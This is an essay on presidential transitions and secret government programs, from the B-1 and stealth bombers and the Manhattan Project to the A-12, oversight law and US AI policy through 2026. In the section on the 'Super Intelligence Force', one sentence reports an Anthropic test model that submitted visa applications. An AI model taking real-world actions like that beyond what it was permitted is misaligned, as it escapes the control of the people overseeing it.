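The B-1's cancellation shocked Rockwell's employees, and one company official called the decision "the best-kept secret since the atom bomb". Time reported that 40,000 people already worked on the B-1 and that no president had ever canceled so large a weapon so close to production.

Congress might have forced Carter to build the B-1 anyway. The House voted 202 to 199 to remove production money, according to a Responsible Statecraft article by someone who lobbied against the bomber. The article attributes the narrow victory partly to the Air Force, which worried about what such an expensive bomber would do to the rest of its budget and did not fight as hard as it could have.

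But the Air Force still wanted a new bomber. By September 1977 it was asking Brown for a larger version of the existing FB-111 that would use some of the B-1's technology. Lance advised opposing any attempt by Congress to start that program (*Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (Lance)*), and Carter agreed. Research on the B-1 continued, and the test aircraft flew until 1981.

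Carter meanwhile expanded the stealth work. In November 1978, Lockheed received a contract for the aircraft that became the F-117, a small attack plane that the Pentagon called a fighter. A few members of Congress approved the money in secret. The F-117 first flew in June 1981, five months after Reagan took office, and was ready for combat by 1983.

### The disclosure of August 1980

By the summer of 1980, Reagan was accusing Carter of neglecting the country's defenses, and the canceled B-1 was one of his best examples. In August, several news organizations reported that the Pentagon had developed aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Brown confirmed the reports on 22 August at a news conference with William Perry, the under secretary in charge of research, and an Air Force general. Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) records his announcement that the United States could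 build aircraft that existing air defenses "cannot" successfully intercept.

Reagan's supporters said that Carter had given away a military secret to win votes. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of a military journal, told a House subcommittee that a high-level defense official had leaked the story to him, according to *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980). Retired Admiral Elmo Zumwalt cited unnamed officials who said that Carter had personally decided on the leak. Carter denied it and ordered the Justice Department and the FBI to find the source, according to NZPA's *F.B.I. probe of leak*.

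Brown denied any political motive. He said that confirming the program's existence was a way to protect its vital details (Burt 1980, *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*). This argument was reasonable, because once newspapers knew that stealth existed, a firm line between what officials would and would not admit might have discouraged further leaks.

The subcommittee did not accept it. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information*, appeared in February 1981, after Carter had left office. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure* quotes the report as concluding that Brown had been trying to make the administration "look good in an election year" and had done "serious damage" to national security. Democrats controlled the House, so Republican hostility alone cannot explain the finding.

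No public evidence shows that Carter ordered the leak. But the announcement answered an attack on his record ten weeks before the election, and the administration could have refused to comment. Brown may well have wanted both to protect the details and to help the campaign. The announcement also gave Carter's officials their first chance to explain publicly, three years after the decision, why the country might not need the B-1.

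The parties swapped roles in October 1988, when Reagan's Pentagon prepared to reveal the F-117 shortly before an election in which his vice president was running. The Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* reports that objections from Congress stopped the briefing. The Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft on 10 November, two days after the vote.

### Reagan's two bombers

Reagan took office having promised to rebuild American forces, and he had to choose between two bombers. The B-1 could be ready within a few years. The stealth bomber was expected to survive Soviet defenses much better, but nobody had built one.

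Reagan chose to build both the B-1 and the stealth bomber. According to the Congressional Research Service (1981), his administration added $2.4 billion to the next defense budget for a new bomber months before saying which aircraft it would buy. On 2 October 1981 he announced that it would buy 100 B-1Bs, a modified version of the B-1. That autumn Northrop won the secret contract for the stealth bomber, which became the B-2.

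The B-1 was much easier to revive because Carter had kept it in research, so Rockwell still had designs, engineers and test results. The aircraft also changed over the four lost years. The B-1B could carry cruise missiles, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that stealth techniques gave it a much smaller radar signature than the original. So the delay produced some of the benefits Brzezinski had predicted, though Carter had not intended to build the bomber at all.

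Hodgson, who studied the B-1, sees its cancellation and revival as part of a long dispute between the armed services and civilian leaders over how much weight to give analysis and how much to give military judgment. A new president could reopen that dispute as long as the Air Force still wanted a bomber and a company could still make one.

The B-2 lost political support more gradually. The Air Force planned to buy 132 and first showed the aircraft to the public in November 1988, near the end of Reagan's presidency. George H. W. Bush's secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, cut the plan to 75 in April 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Bush limited the purchase to 20. Bill Clinton resisted supporters' campaign to buy more, but in 1996 he approved converting a test aircraft into a twenty-first operational bomber.

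Counting research and development, the 21 B-2s cost an average of more than $2 billion each. The average was so high partly because Bush made his cuts after the government had paid for most of the design work and the factories. Young (2022), in *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, argues that the program ended early because the combination of forces that had supported it broke down. The Soviet threat was probably the most important of these forces, but secrecy also mattered, because until the late 1980s few of the people who might have objected to the B-2's cost knew how much it was.

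### When a president can reverse course

The two reviews had more in common than their subjects suggest, but Nixon had fewer opponents to overcome:

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | B-1, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from outside the program | Scientists with access to secrets, and a study by several departments | A White House analyst and the budget office |
| Work already done | 25 years of research, with finished weapons in storage | 11 years of development, with three aircraft |
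| Industrial supporters | Few, since most of the work took place in government laboratories | About 40,000 workers and contractors in 48 states |
| Military supporters | The Joint Chiefs, though no service depended on the weapons | The Air Force, which worried about the cost |
| Publicity | Strong public criticism; the CIA's part was secret | A campaign issue; stealth was secret |
| Replacement | Nuclear weapons | B-52s with cruise missiles |

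Both presidents had a replacement for the weapon they gave up, and this seems to have mattered more than anything else. Nixon could tell the Joint Chiefs that nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack, and Carter could point to cruise missiles that would be ready sooner than most of the B-1s. In 1961, Kennedy had no replacement for Eisenhower's predelegation, so he left it in force.

People who expected future income from a weapons program were a bigger obstacle to cancelling it than the money already spent. The B-1 was harder to stop than the biological program, even though it was only about to enter production and the biological program already had finished weapons and a production plant. Few voters or companies depended on germ weapons, whereas Rockwell and its suppliers had political supporters in nearly every state. It helped Carter that the previous administration had agreed to a contract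 that let the government cancel cheaply until 30 June.

Advice from outside the program also influenced both decisions by giving the presidents specific reasons to doubt the experts who wanted to continue. Utgoff could show Carter where the Pentagon's figures came from. The science advisers could tell Nixon what germs would and would not do on a battlefield. In both cases, the advisers had access to the secrets before the president had to choose.

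The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Protest helped to start the review of biological weapons, and opponents of the B-1 could campaign against an aircraft they had seen in photographs. No comparable movement could form against stealth, and the F-117 and B-2 passed from Carter to Reagan with little argument. Public debate might not have stopped them, however, because the technology worked and many of the B-1's critics might have welcomed it as an alternative.

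Nixon's reversal has lasted much longer than Carter's. After he renounced germ weapons, the Army destroyed them, closed the production lines and turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research, and the Senate approved a treaty against starting again. A later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the program and break an international agreement. Carter kept the B-1's test aircraft and engineers in case cruise missiles performed poorly. That was sensible in 1977, but it meant Reagan needed only money and Congress's approval to bring the bomber back.

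## Who else knows: Congress, career officials and records

The B-1's engineers, test aircraft and files remained after Carter left office, but the White House keeps much less. Most political staff leave by noon on 20 January, and the National Security Council's files go to the archives. A new president who wants to know about an inherited program then depends on a few members of Congress, on career officials and contractors, and on whatever files the archives can send back.

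### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Roosevelt approved the full-scale Manhattan Project on 28 December 1942. The plan he was given itemized $500 million, and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive. Congress provided this money, but very few of its members knew what it was for.

In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of 25 February (Patterson, 1945), Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Stimson how the Manhattan Project was funded. The money came from the Army engineers' budget and a fund for "expediting production", which Patterson supervised. When the War Department needed more, its officials met secretly with a House appropriations subcommittee, mentioned the project in general terms and said it was the reason the sums were so large. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the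 Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders put the money inside bigger bills and told colleagues that it was for the war and beyond questioning. Congress authorized $800 million this way in 1944. Only eight legislators knew the purpose, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

By early 1945 the arrangement was under strain because the project employed 120,000 people and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. In February Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into the project. He told the members that it had already spent $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

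On 24 February Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Patterson had talked him out of visiting it a year earlier. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Vannevar Bush and some of the country's best companies were behind it. The House was due to debate the money within days, so Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested a tour of the main sites by two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion".

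Engel could threaten the budget, but he did not know enough to question the weapon. The leaders who knew about the weapon had learned of it from Stimson and had no independent way to check what he told them. Less than seven weeks after Patterson wrote his memorandum, Truman became president knowing less about the project than the Speaker of the House did.

### What the government must now tell Congress

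Congress no longer relies on private talks of this kind. Under Title 10, section 119 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1987 (summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*), the secretary of defense must report on the department's special access programs by 1 March each year. The report goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, including the subcommittees that handle defense spending. The department must also notify these committees and wait 30 days before starting a new special access program.

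The March deadline falls 40 days after the inauguration, so a new secretary of defense soon has to sign a list of the department's secret programs. A president-elect has no right to a comparable list.

A later law bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the access to classified programs that the committees had when the defense authorization act for 2022 became law, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*.

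For a waived program, the secretary can leave information out of the reports after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. That makes eight people, or up to twelve if the appropriations subcommittees count separately. The waiver covers what goes into the reports and does not mention the 30-day wait. A parallel section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the agency that builds nuclear weapons waive the wait as well, but the leaders of its congressional committees must still be told about the program.

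Covert action has a separate rule. The president must normally report a finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president can limit the report to the "Gang of Eight":

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate
- the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee

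Since 2010 the president has also had to give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days the president must either let them see it or explain in writing why access must still be limited.

The legislators who are told about waived weapons programs need not include any of the Gang of Eight. If a president uses a secret weapon in a covert operation, those legislators may know about the technology while the Gang of Eight knows about the operation.

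### What a legislator can do with a secret

A legislator who learns of a program can question the officials responsible and try to restrict its funding. Congress can set funding limits in a classified annex to a spending bill, which members read in a secure room. But restricting funds takes votes, and most members cannot know what they are voting on when the program is waived. They have to trust a committee chair, much as the House trusted its leaders in 1944. This gives the chair considerable power, while a senior minority member may do little more than object.

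Members of Congress who are briefed on a secret program can find it frustrating to object. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a White House briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The public learned of his doubts only after the *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005.

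The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could in theory describe a secret weapon on the Senate floor. But the Senate could then remove the senator from a committee or expel them, and officials would tell that senator very little afterward.

The same secrecy applies to a president-elect, so a committee leader who knows of a waived program has no authority to describe it to them. After noon on 20 January the leader can raise it with the new president, but no law requires this, and the leader may well assume that the Pentagon has already done so.

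### People who stay when the White House staff leaves

Most of the people working on a secret program keep their jobs through a change of president. Career civil servants and military officers run the program office, and the contractor's engineers know why earlier designs failed. Without them, each new administration would have to start again, and few programs would survive long enough to produce anything.

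Career officials also decide what to report. A program manager's account may pass through several offices before it reaches the White House, and people at each stage can shorten it or make it sound more hopeful without lying. Bissell did this with the Joint Chiefs' estimate for Cuba in 1961.

Contractors have the most detailed knowledge and often the largest financial stake. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, have less to gain from a program and can demand its files. But they may not keep their jobs through a transition. Reagan dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some of them. Trump dismissed about 17 in his first week back in office in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

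Organizations that review secret programs also need access to them. In May 1989, four months into George H. W. Bush's presidency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Special Access Programs* (GAO, 1989). It found that the Pentagon had assigned more organizations to review these programs, but some had trouble getting access in time. The Air Force and Navy did not routinely file their annual reports or tell the responsible Pentagon official when a program started or ended, so the official lacked the information needed to do the job.

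### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack plane for the Navy's aircraft carriers. Bush and his secretary of defense, Cheney, inherited the program from Reagan. It had been a special access program since it began in 1984, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 the Navy signed a development contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics that capped the government's payment at $4.777 billion for eight test aircraft and related equipment. The first aircraft was due to fly in June 1990. Because of the cap, it seemed that the companies would have to pay for any overrun.

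In December 1989 Cheney ordered a review of the A-12 and three other aircraft. Pentagon staff had already noticed trouble, but the review did not pass their warnings on to him:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff describe overruns and delays in a draft budget paper |
| 5 January 1990 | The program manager and other Navy officials assure the review's working group that the A-12 is on schedule and will stay under its ceiling |
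| 28 March | Analysts in Cheney's department estimate that it is $1 billion over the ceiling and at least a year late |
| 26 April | Cheney announces that the program will continue, with 620 aircraft for the Navy instead of 858 |
| 31 May | The Navy orders the first six production aircraft for $1.198 billion |
| 1 June | The companies tell the Navy that they will miss the first flight date, cannot absorb the overrun and cannot meet some specifications |

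John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, had received the March estimate. According to the inspector general, Betti accepted general assurances from the Navy and the companies without making them show where the analysts had gone wrong. He resigned in December 1990. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), Wayne Abba, then the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance, calls the revelation of the A-12's difficulties "seemingly sudden".

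Even the two contractors, which shared the A-12 contract equally, reported different results for the quarter ending in June 1990. General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the aircraft, while McDonnell Douglas reported none. The inspector general found that McDonnell Douglas was counting on vague cost savings and on claims against the government that it had not yet submitted.

On 7 January 1991 Cheney decided not to ask Congress for more money, and the Navy canceled the contract. The government tried to recover $1.35 billion it had paid the companies for work they had not delivered. Cheney had the power to stop the program, but he got an accurate account of it only after he had initially decided to continue it.

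People disagree about how much of this was due to secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists it among several causes and reports that officials working for Cheney and for the secretary of the Navy could not get access to examine the project. A Navy inquiry concluded instead that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had used them properly, and the inspector general agreed with its account of events. The inquiry has a point, since the analysts who raised the alarm did have access. But so few people could see the figures that hardly anyone could support the analysts, which probably made it easier for Betti to take the Navy's word. The inspector general's office also advised Cheney to address oversight of special access programs.

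Congress contributed a lot to the investigations. Representative Andy Ireland asked for the inquiry that found Betti at fault, and Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, noticed that the two companies had reported different losses. Both men wrote after Cheney had made his decision.

### Why the National Security Council's files leave

Until the 1970s, presidents treated their White House papers as personal property. Those from Herbert Hoover onward donated their papers to the government, but on their own terms, and a successor needed permission to see them. *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae* (Ayer, Bellinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Kennedy administration. French officials claimed that the United States had failed to support France and Britain when the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear attack in 1956. Kennedy's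 officials asked the custodian of Eisenhower's papers for documents to rebut the claim. The custodian doubted that national security was involved and wanted the secretary of defense to ask Eisenhower personally. Kennedy's officials dropped the request, partly to stay on good terms with Eisenhower.

Nixon made an agreement that would have let him destroy his White House tapes. Congress stopped him with a special law in 1974 and passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978 to cover later presidents. Under the Act, presidential records belong to the United States, and legal custody passes to the Archivist, the head of the National Archives, when a president leaves office.

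The National Security Council's files are included in the president's records because its staff advise the president. In January 2009, two Boeing 747s, another cargo plane and 25 trucks carried George W. Bush's records and gifts to Texas, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Trudy Huskamp Peterson, John W. Carlin* (Peterson, Carlin and colleagues, 2026). Many career officials on the council's staff serve both the outgoing and incoming presidents, so they may have to ask the Archives for papers they wrote a few weeks earlier.

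A different law covers the Pentagon, the CIA and the Department of Energy, whose files stay where they are. A new president can still get a weapon's test results and contracts from the department that runs the program. But the White House's own records leave at the end of an administration. They show what the last president heard, which objections advisers raised and what the president promised foreign leaders. Some of this is recorded nowhere else, so a successor who reads only the department's files will get the department's view of how the program came about.

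### How long it takes to get them back

The public generally has to wait at least five years for presidential records, but the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to restricted access* lets a sitting president request them at any time if the president needs the information for current business and cannot get it elsewhere. Peterson and her colleagues, who include several former heads of the Archives, write that the most frequent requests come from a new president's national security advisers.

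The eCFR's *Accessing Presidential Records*, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the steps:

1. The White House writes to the Archivist and, where practicable, identifies the records "with reasonable specificity".
2. The Archivist notifies the former president, who has 30 days to claim that a constitutional privilege protects them.
3. If the former president makes a claim, the Archivist has up to 30 days to ask whether the sitting president will uphold it.
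4. If the sitting president does not, the Archivist releases the records 60 days after receiving the claim, unless a court forbids it.

An undisputed request should therefore take about a month and a disputed one about 90 days, or longer if the former president sues. The Archivist can change the deadlines, so an urgent request may go faster. At the standard pace, a new president whose first-day request was disputed would wait slightly longer than Kennedy had between taking office and the Bay of Pigs.

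Asking for specific records is also difficult for someone who doesn't know that a program exists. The Act preserves only what people wrote down, so it would not have helped anyone find Helms's oral order to get rid of the CIA's toxins.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional, and historians and watchdog groups sued. The administration says that papers created in Trump's White House belong to Trump, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* It argues that the Act discourages frank advice and lets Congress intrude on the presidency. On 20 May a judge ordered officials to keep complying while the case continues, including by preserving messages on the Signal app, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). An appeals court heard the case in October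 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

The Act already addresses the administration's reasonable concern about frank advice by letting a president keep confidential advice from the public for twelve years. Ayer and colleagues, who served presidents of both parties, say the Act never affected the advice they gave. If the administration wins, an outgoing president could take the council's files home, and a successor would again have to ask permission to see them.

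### Is this enough oversight?

Defenders of the current rules can point out that, under them, no Pentagon program should be as well hidden as the Manhattan Project was. At least eight legislators, from both parties, should know about even a waived program. The committees control its funding each year, and inspectors general and auditors can investigate it. Telling more people would increase the risk of a leak, which can destroy the value of a weapon that depends on surprise.

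Critics can argue that secrecy toward Congress protects less than officials suppose, since the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos while Representative Engel was still asking what the money was for. They can also argue that most of what outsiders know comes from the program itself. Legislators hear from its managers, reports to Congress use its figures, and the records show what its managers told the last president. If the managers are wrong or too hopeful, everyone else may be wrong too, including a new president who consults all these sources.

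The defenders are mostly right that a successor can find out that a program exists. Someone outside the Pentagon should know about it, and the secretary's March report gives the new administration an early reason to look. But the successor may not learn what condition the program is in, as the critics argue. Cheney himself ordered a review that included the A-12, and he still heard the Navy's version.

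The rule that both parties must be told about waived programs gives a new president one source of independent advice. When the presidency changes parties, the new president can consult committee leaders from their own party who followed these programs in opposition, sometimes for years, and whose careers do not depend on the programs. These leaders may lack technical staff, as Rockefeller did, but they will probably remember which questions the last administration avoided.

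## What the US government controls in advanced AI, and what passed between presidents in 2025

The government owned the weapons in the earlier cases, even when contractors had designed them. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other private companies develop and own the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The government buys these models, tests some of them and tries to coordinate the companies. As of early December 2026, it has not publicly acknowledged any classified project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

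The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no secret project exists, because officials are not allowed to admit that an unacknowledged special access program exists. But a project as large as those of the leading companies would be hard to hide. It would need enormous amounts of electricity and specialized chips, and it would have to hire researchers whose colleagues would notice them leaving. Smaller classified work, such as adapting a company's model for intelligence analysts, would be much easier to hide, and official policy already encourages such work.

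### Testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for examining new models early (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company with such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

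The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part, that the NSA may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find risks. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the government does sometimes compel developers to act.

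The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model could approach AGI in other respects and still fall below it, though a model that capable would probably be good at hacking too. The tests are classified, so a new president's advisers would need clearances to learn how the NSA had judged each model.

### The June 2026 security memorandum

Trump signed a broader directive three days later, on 5 June. The Congressional Research Service and CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* give that date, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives 6 June.

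The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company keeps violating the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year.

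Three other provisions could support a classified AGI project, though none of them orders one:

- Officials had 90 days to plan access to advanced computing, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale".
- Agencies may develop AI internally when a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons.
- A classified annex on sensitive national security issues was due within 90 days, by 3 September.

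The high-security facilities could just run models that the government has bought. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum. The annex is harder to assess from outside because the public memorandum shows only that it was due and roughly what it concerns, so a new president would need to ask for it.

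Klare sees the two June directives as a more cautious turn after a period of relative freedom for the companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights "lip service". They are partly describing different things, because the memorandum places firm new limits on suppliers, while its limits on the government mostly repeat existing law.

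### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause about suppliers followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)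 takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters also covered that ruling in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

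The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withhold in the middle of a war. But under the Pentagon's preferred wording, the limits on use depend heavily on how the current administration's lawyers read the law, and those lawyers change with the president. A prohibition in the contract would stay in force after an inauguration until somebody renegotiated it. Anthropic's terms would therefore have restrained Trump's successor as well as Trump. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the company to set those terms.

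The dispute also shows how slowly the government can change suppliers. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove one company's software, more than twice the length of a presidential transition. A new president could order a switch on the first day and still depend on the old model for months.

### Shares in the companies

On the day he signed the security memorandum, Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar argument days earlier. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership.

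Partial ownership would not amount to a government AGI project. A minority shareholder can usually vote and collect dividends but cannot tell engineers what to train or demand a copy of a model. Any shares the government acquired would pass to the next administration like other federal property. The government's financial interest in the companies' success could make it more awkward for the new president to restrain them.

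### A task force with a misleading name

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is not a project to build superintelligence, which in AI research usually means AI far more capable than any human.

An executive order that Trump signed on 29 September tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order kept the existing legal definition and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The existing definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives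 set by people. A program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes could qualify. Anyone searching government papers for a secret superintelligence project will therefore find the term applied to routine software.

The other leaders of the task force are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They held their first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

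At that meeting they agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss any new laws or rules. The Pentagon's representative will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. That week the leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. The first case they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

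Having the intelligence director in charge of the task force may make it easier to discuss classified work. But so far the task force resembles the committees that coordinate policy around a program, and there is no public evidence that it is running one.

### What Joe Biden handed to Trump

The handover of January 2025 was the first since ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue. Biden left Trump two executive orders on AI and a national security memorandum, known as NSM-25. Trump dealt with them at very different speeds:

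| Biden's directive | Signed | What Trump did | Days after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, on AI safety | 30 October 2023 | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 | 0 |
| Executive Order 14141, on AI data centers | 14 January 2025 | Revoked and replaced it on 23 July 2025 | 184 |
| NSM-25, on AI and national security | 24 October 2024 | Replaced it on 5 June 2026 | 501 |

The safety order had required companies training the most powerful models to report on that training and share the results of safety tests. Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel it, and he rescinded it on his first day, along with many other orders. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy.

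Much survived that review. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but the new rules still required each agency to have a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, kept its AI testing institute under a new name. In 2024 the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were between an agency and the companies, so canceling an executive order did not automatically end them.

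Biden signed the data center order six days before leaving office. It directed the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to offer federal land to companies building large AI facilities, with conditions on clean energy. Trump left it in force for six months, then replaced it with an order that also offers federal land but speeds up permits and includes gas and coal equipment in the infrastructure it supports. Unlike the Mike test in 1952, which could not be undone, Biden's order committed his successor to very little, because a lease takes far longer than six days to negotiate and sign.

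NSM-25 lasted the longest, although Biden signed it only 12 days before the election. It told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, set limits on dangerous uses, and assigned the NSA to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also had a classified annex. Trump left the memorandum formally in force for more than 16 months, although his White House later called it outdated and complained of its "ideological mandates".

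The administration has not explained the delay. Trump may have considered the memorandum unimportant, or agencies may have stopped following the parts his appointees disliked. He may also have waited because revoking it without a replacement would have left agencies without common rules for AI in secret systems. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's advance authority for commanders partly because he had no alternative. The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance" and orders a new annex, but it does not mention the old secret annex, so the public cannot tell how much of it Trump kept.

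Trump also brought back some of Biden's ideas after dropping them. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called parts of Trump's Executive Order 14409 "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's revoked safety order, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The Congressional Research Service agrees that some of the tasks are similar. Warner exaggerates a little, since Biden required companies to report and Trump only invites them to share their models. But the new order's classified NSA test of hacking abilities is close to what NSM-25 ordered in 2024.

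Statutes proved more durable than any of these directives. Congress defined AI in a law that took effect in January 2021, and Trump's orders still rely on that definition. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data has likewise outlasted many presidents.

The 2025 handover was a mild test because it mostly transferred policy. The companies kept their models, staff and data centers, and they continued working through the inauguration without an order from either president. Most of the documents were public, so Trump's advisers could read them before the inauguration and decide what to cancel. The president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit more that is secret, including the NSA's threshold, the new annex and the models on classified networks.

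### Proposals for a national project

Several people have argued that the government should run the development of AGI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The details were less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests, because the commission mainly wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies.

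Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more detailed case that June in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become decisive in war within a few years and thought private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies. He also thought it absurd to leave such power to chief executives, comparing it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicted that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies, with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

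In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, examined what such a project would need. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, found serious weaknesses in the data centers it would use. Many important components came from China, and a cheap attack could put a site worth billions of dollars out of action for months. They also doubted that the leading companies could protect their models from theft. The government would therefore have to fix the companies' security problems before a national project could be much safer than the current arrangement.

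### The case against one

Some critics think the comparison with the atomic bomb is misleading. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks), accepts that nuclear weapons and AI both give single individuals enormous responsibility. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A president who launches a missile causes the harm directly, while a company that releases a model may cause harm later, when many other people misuse it.

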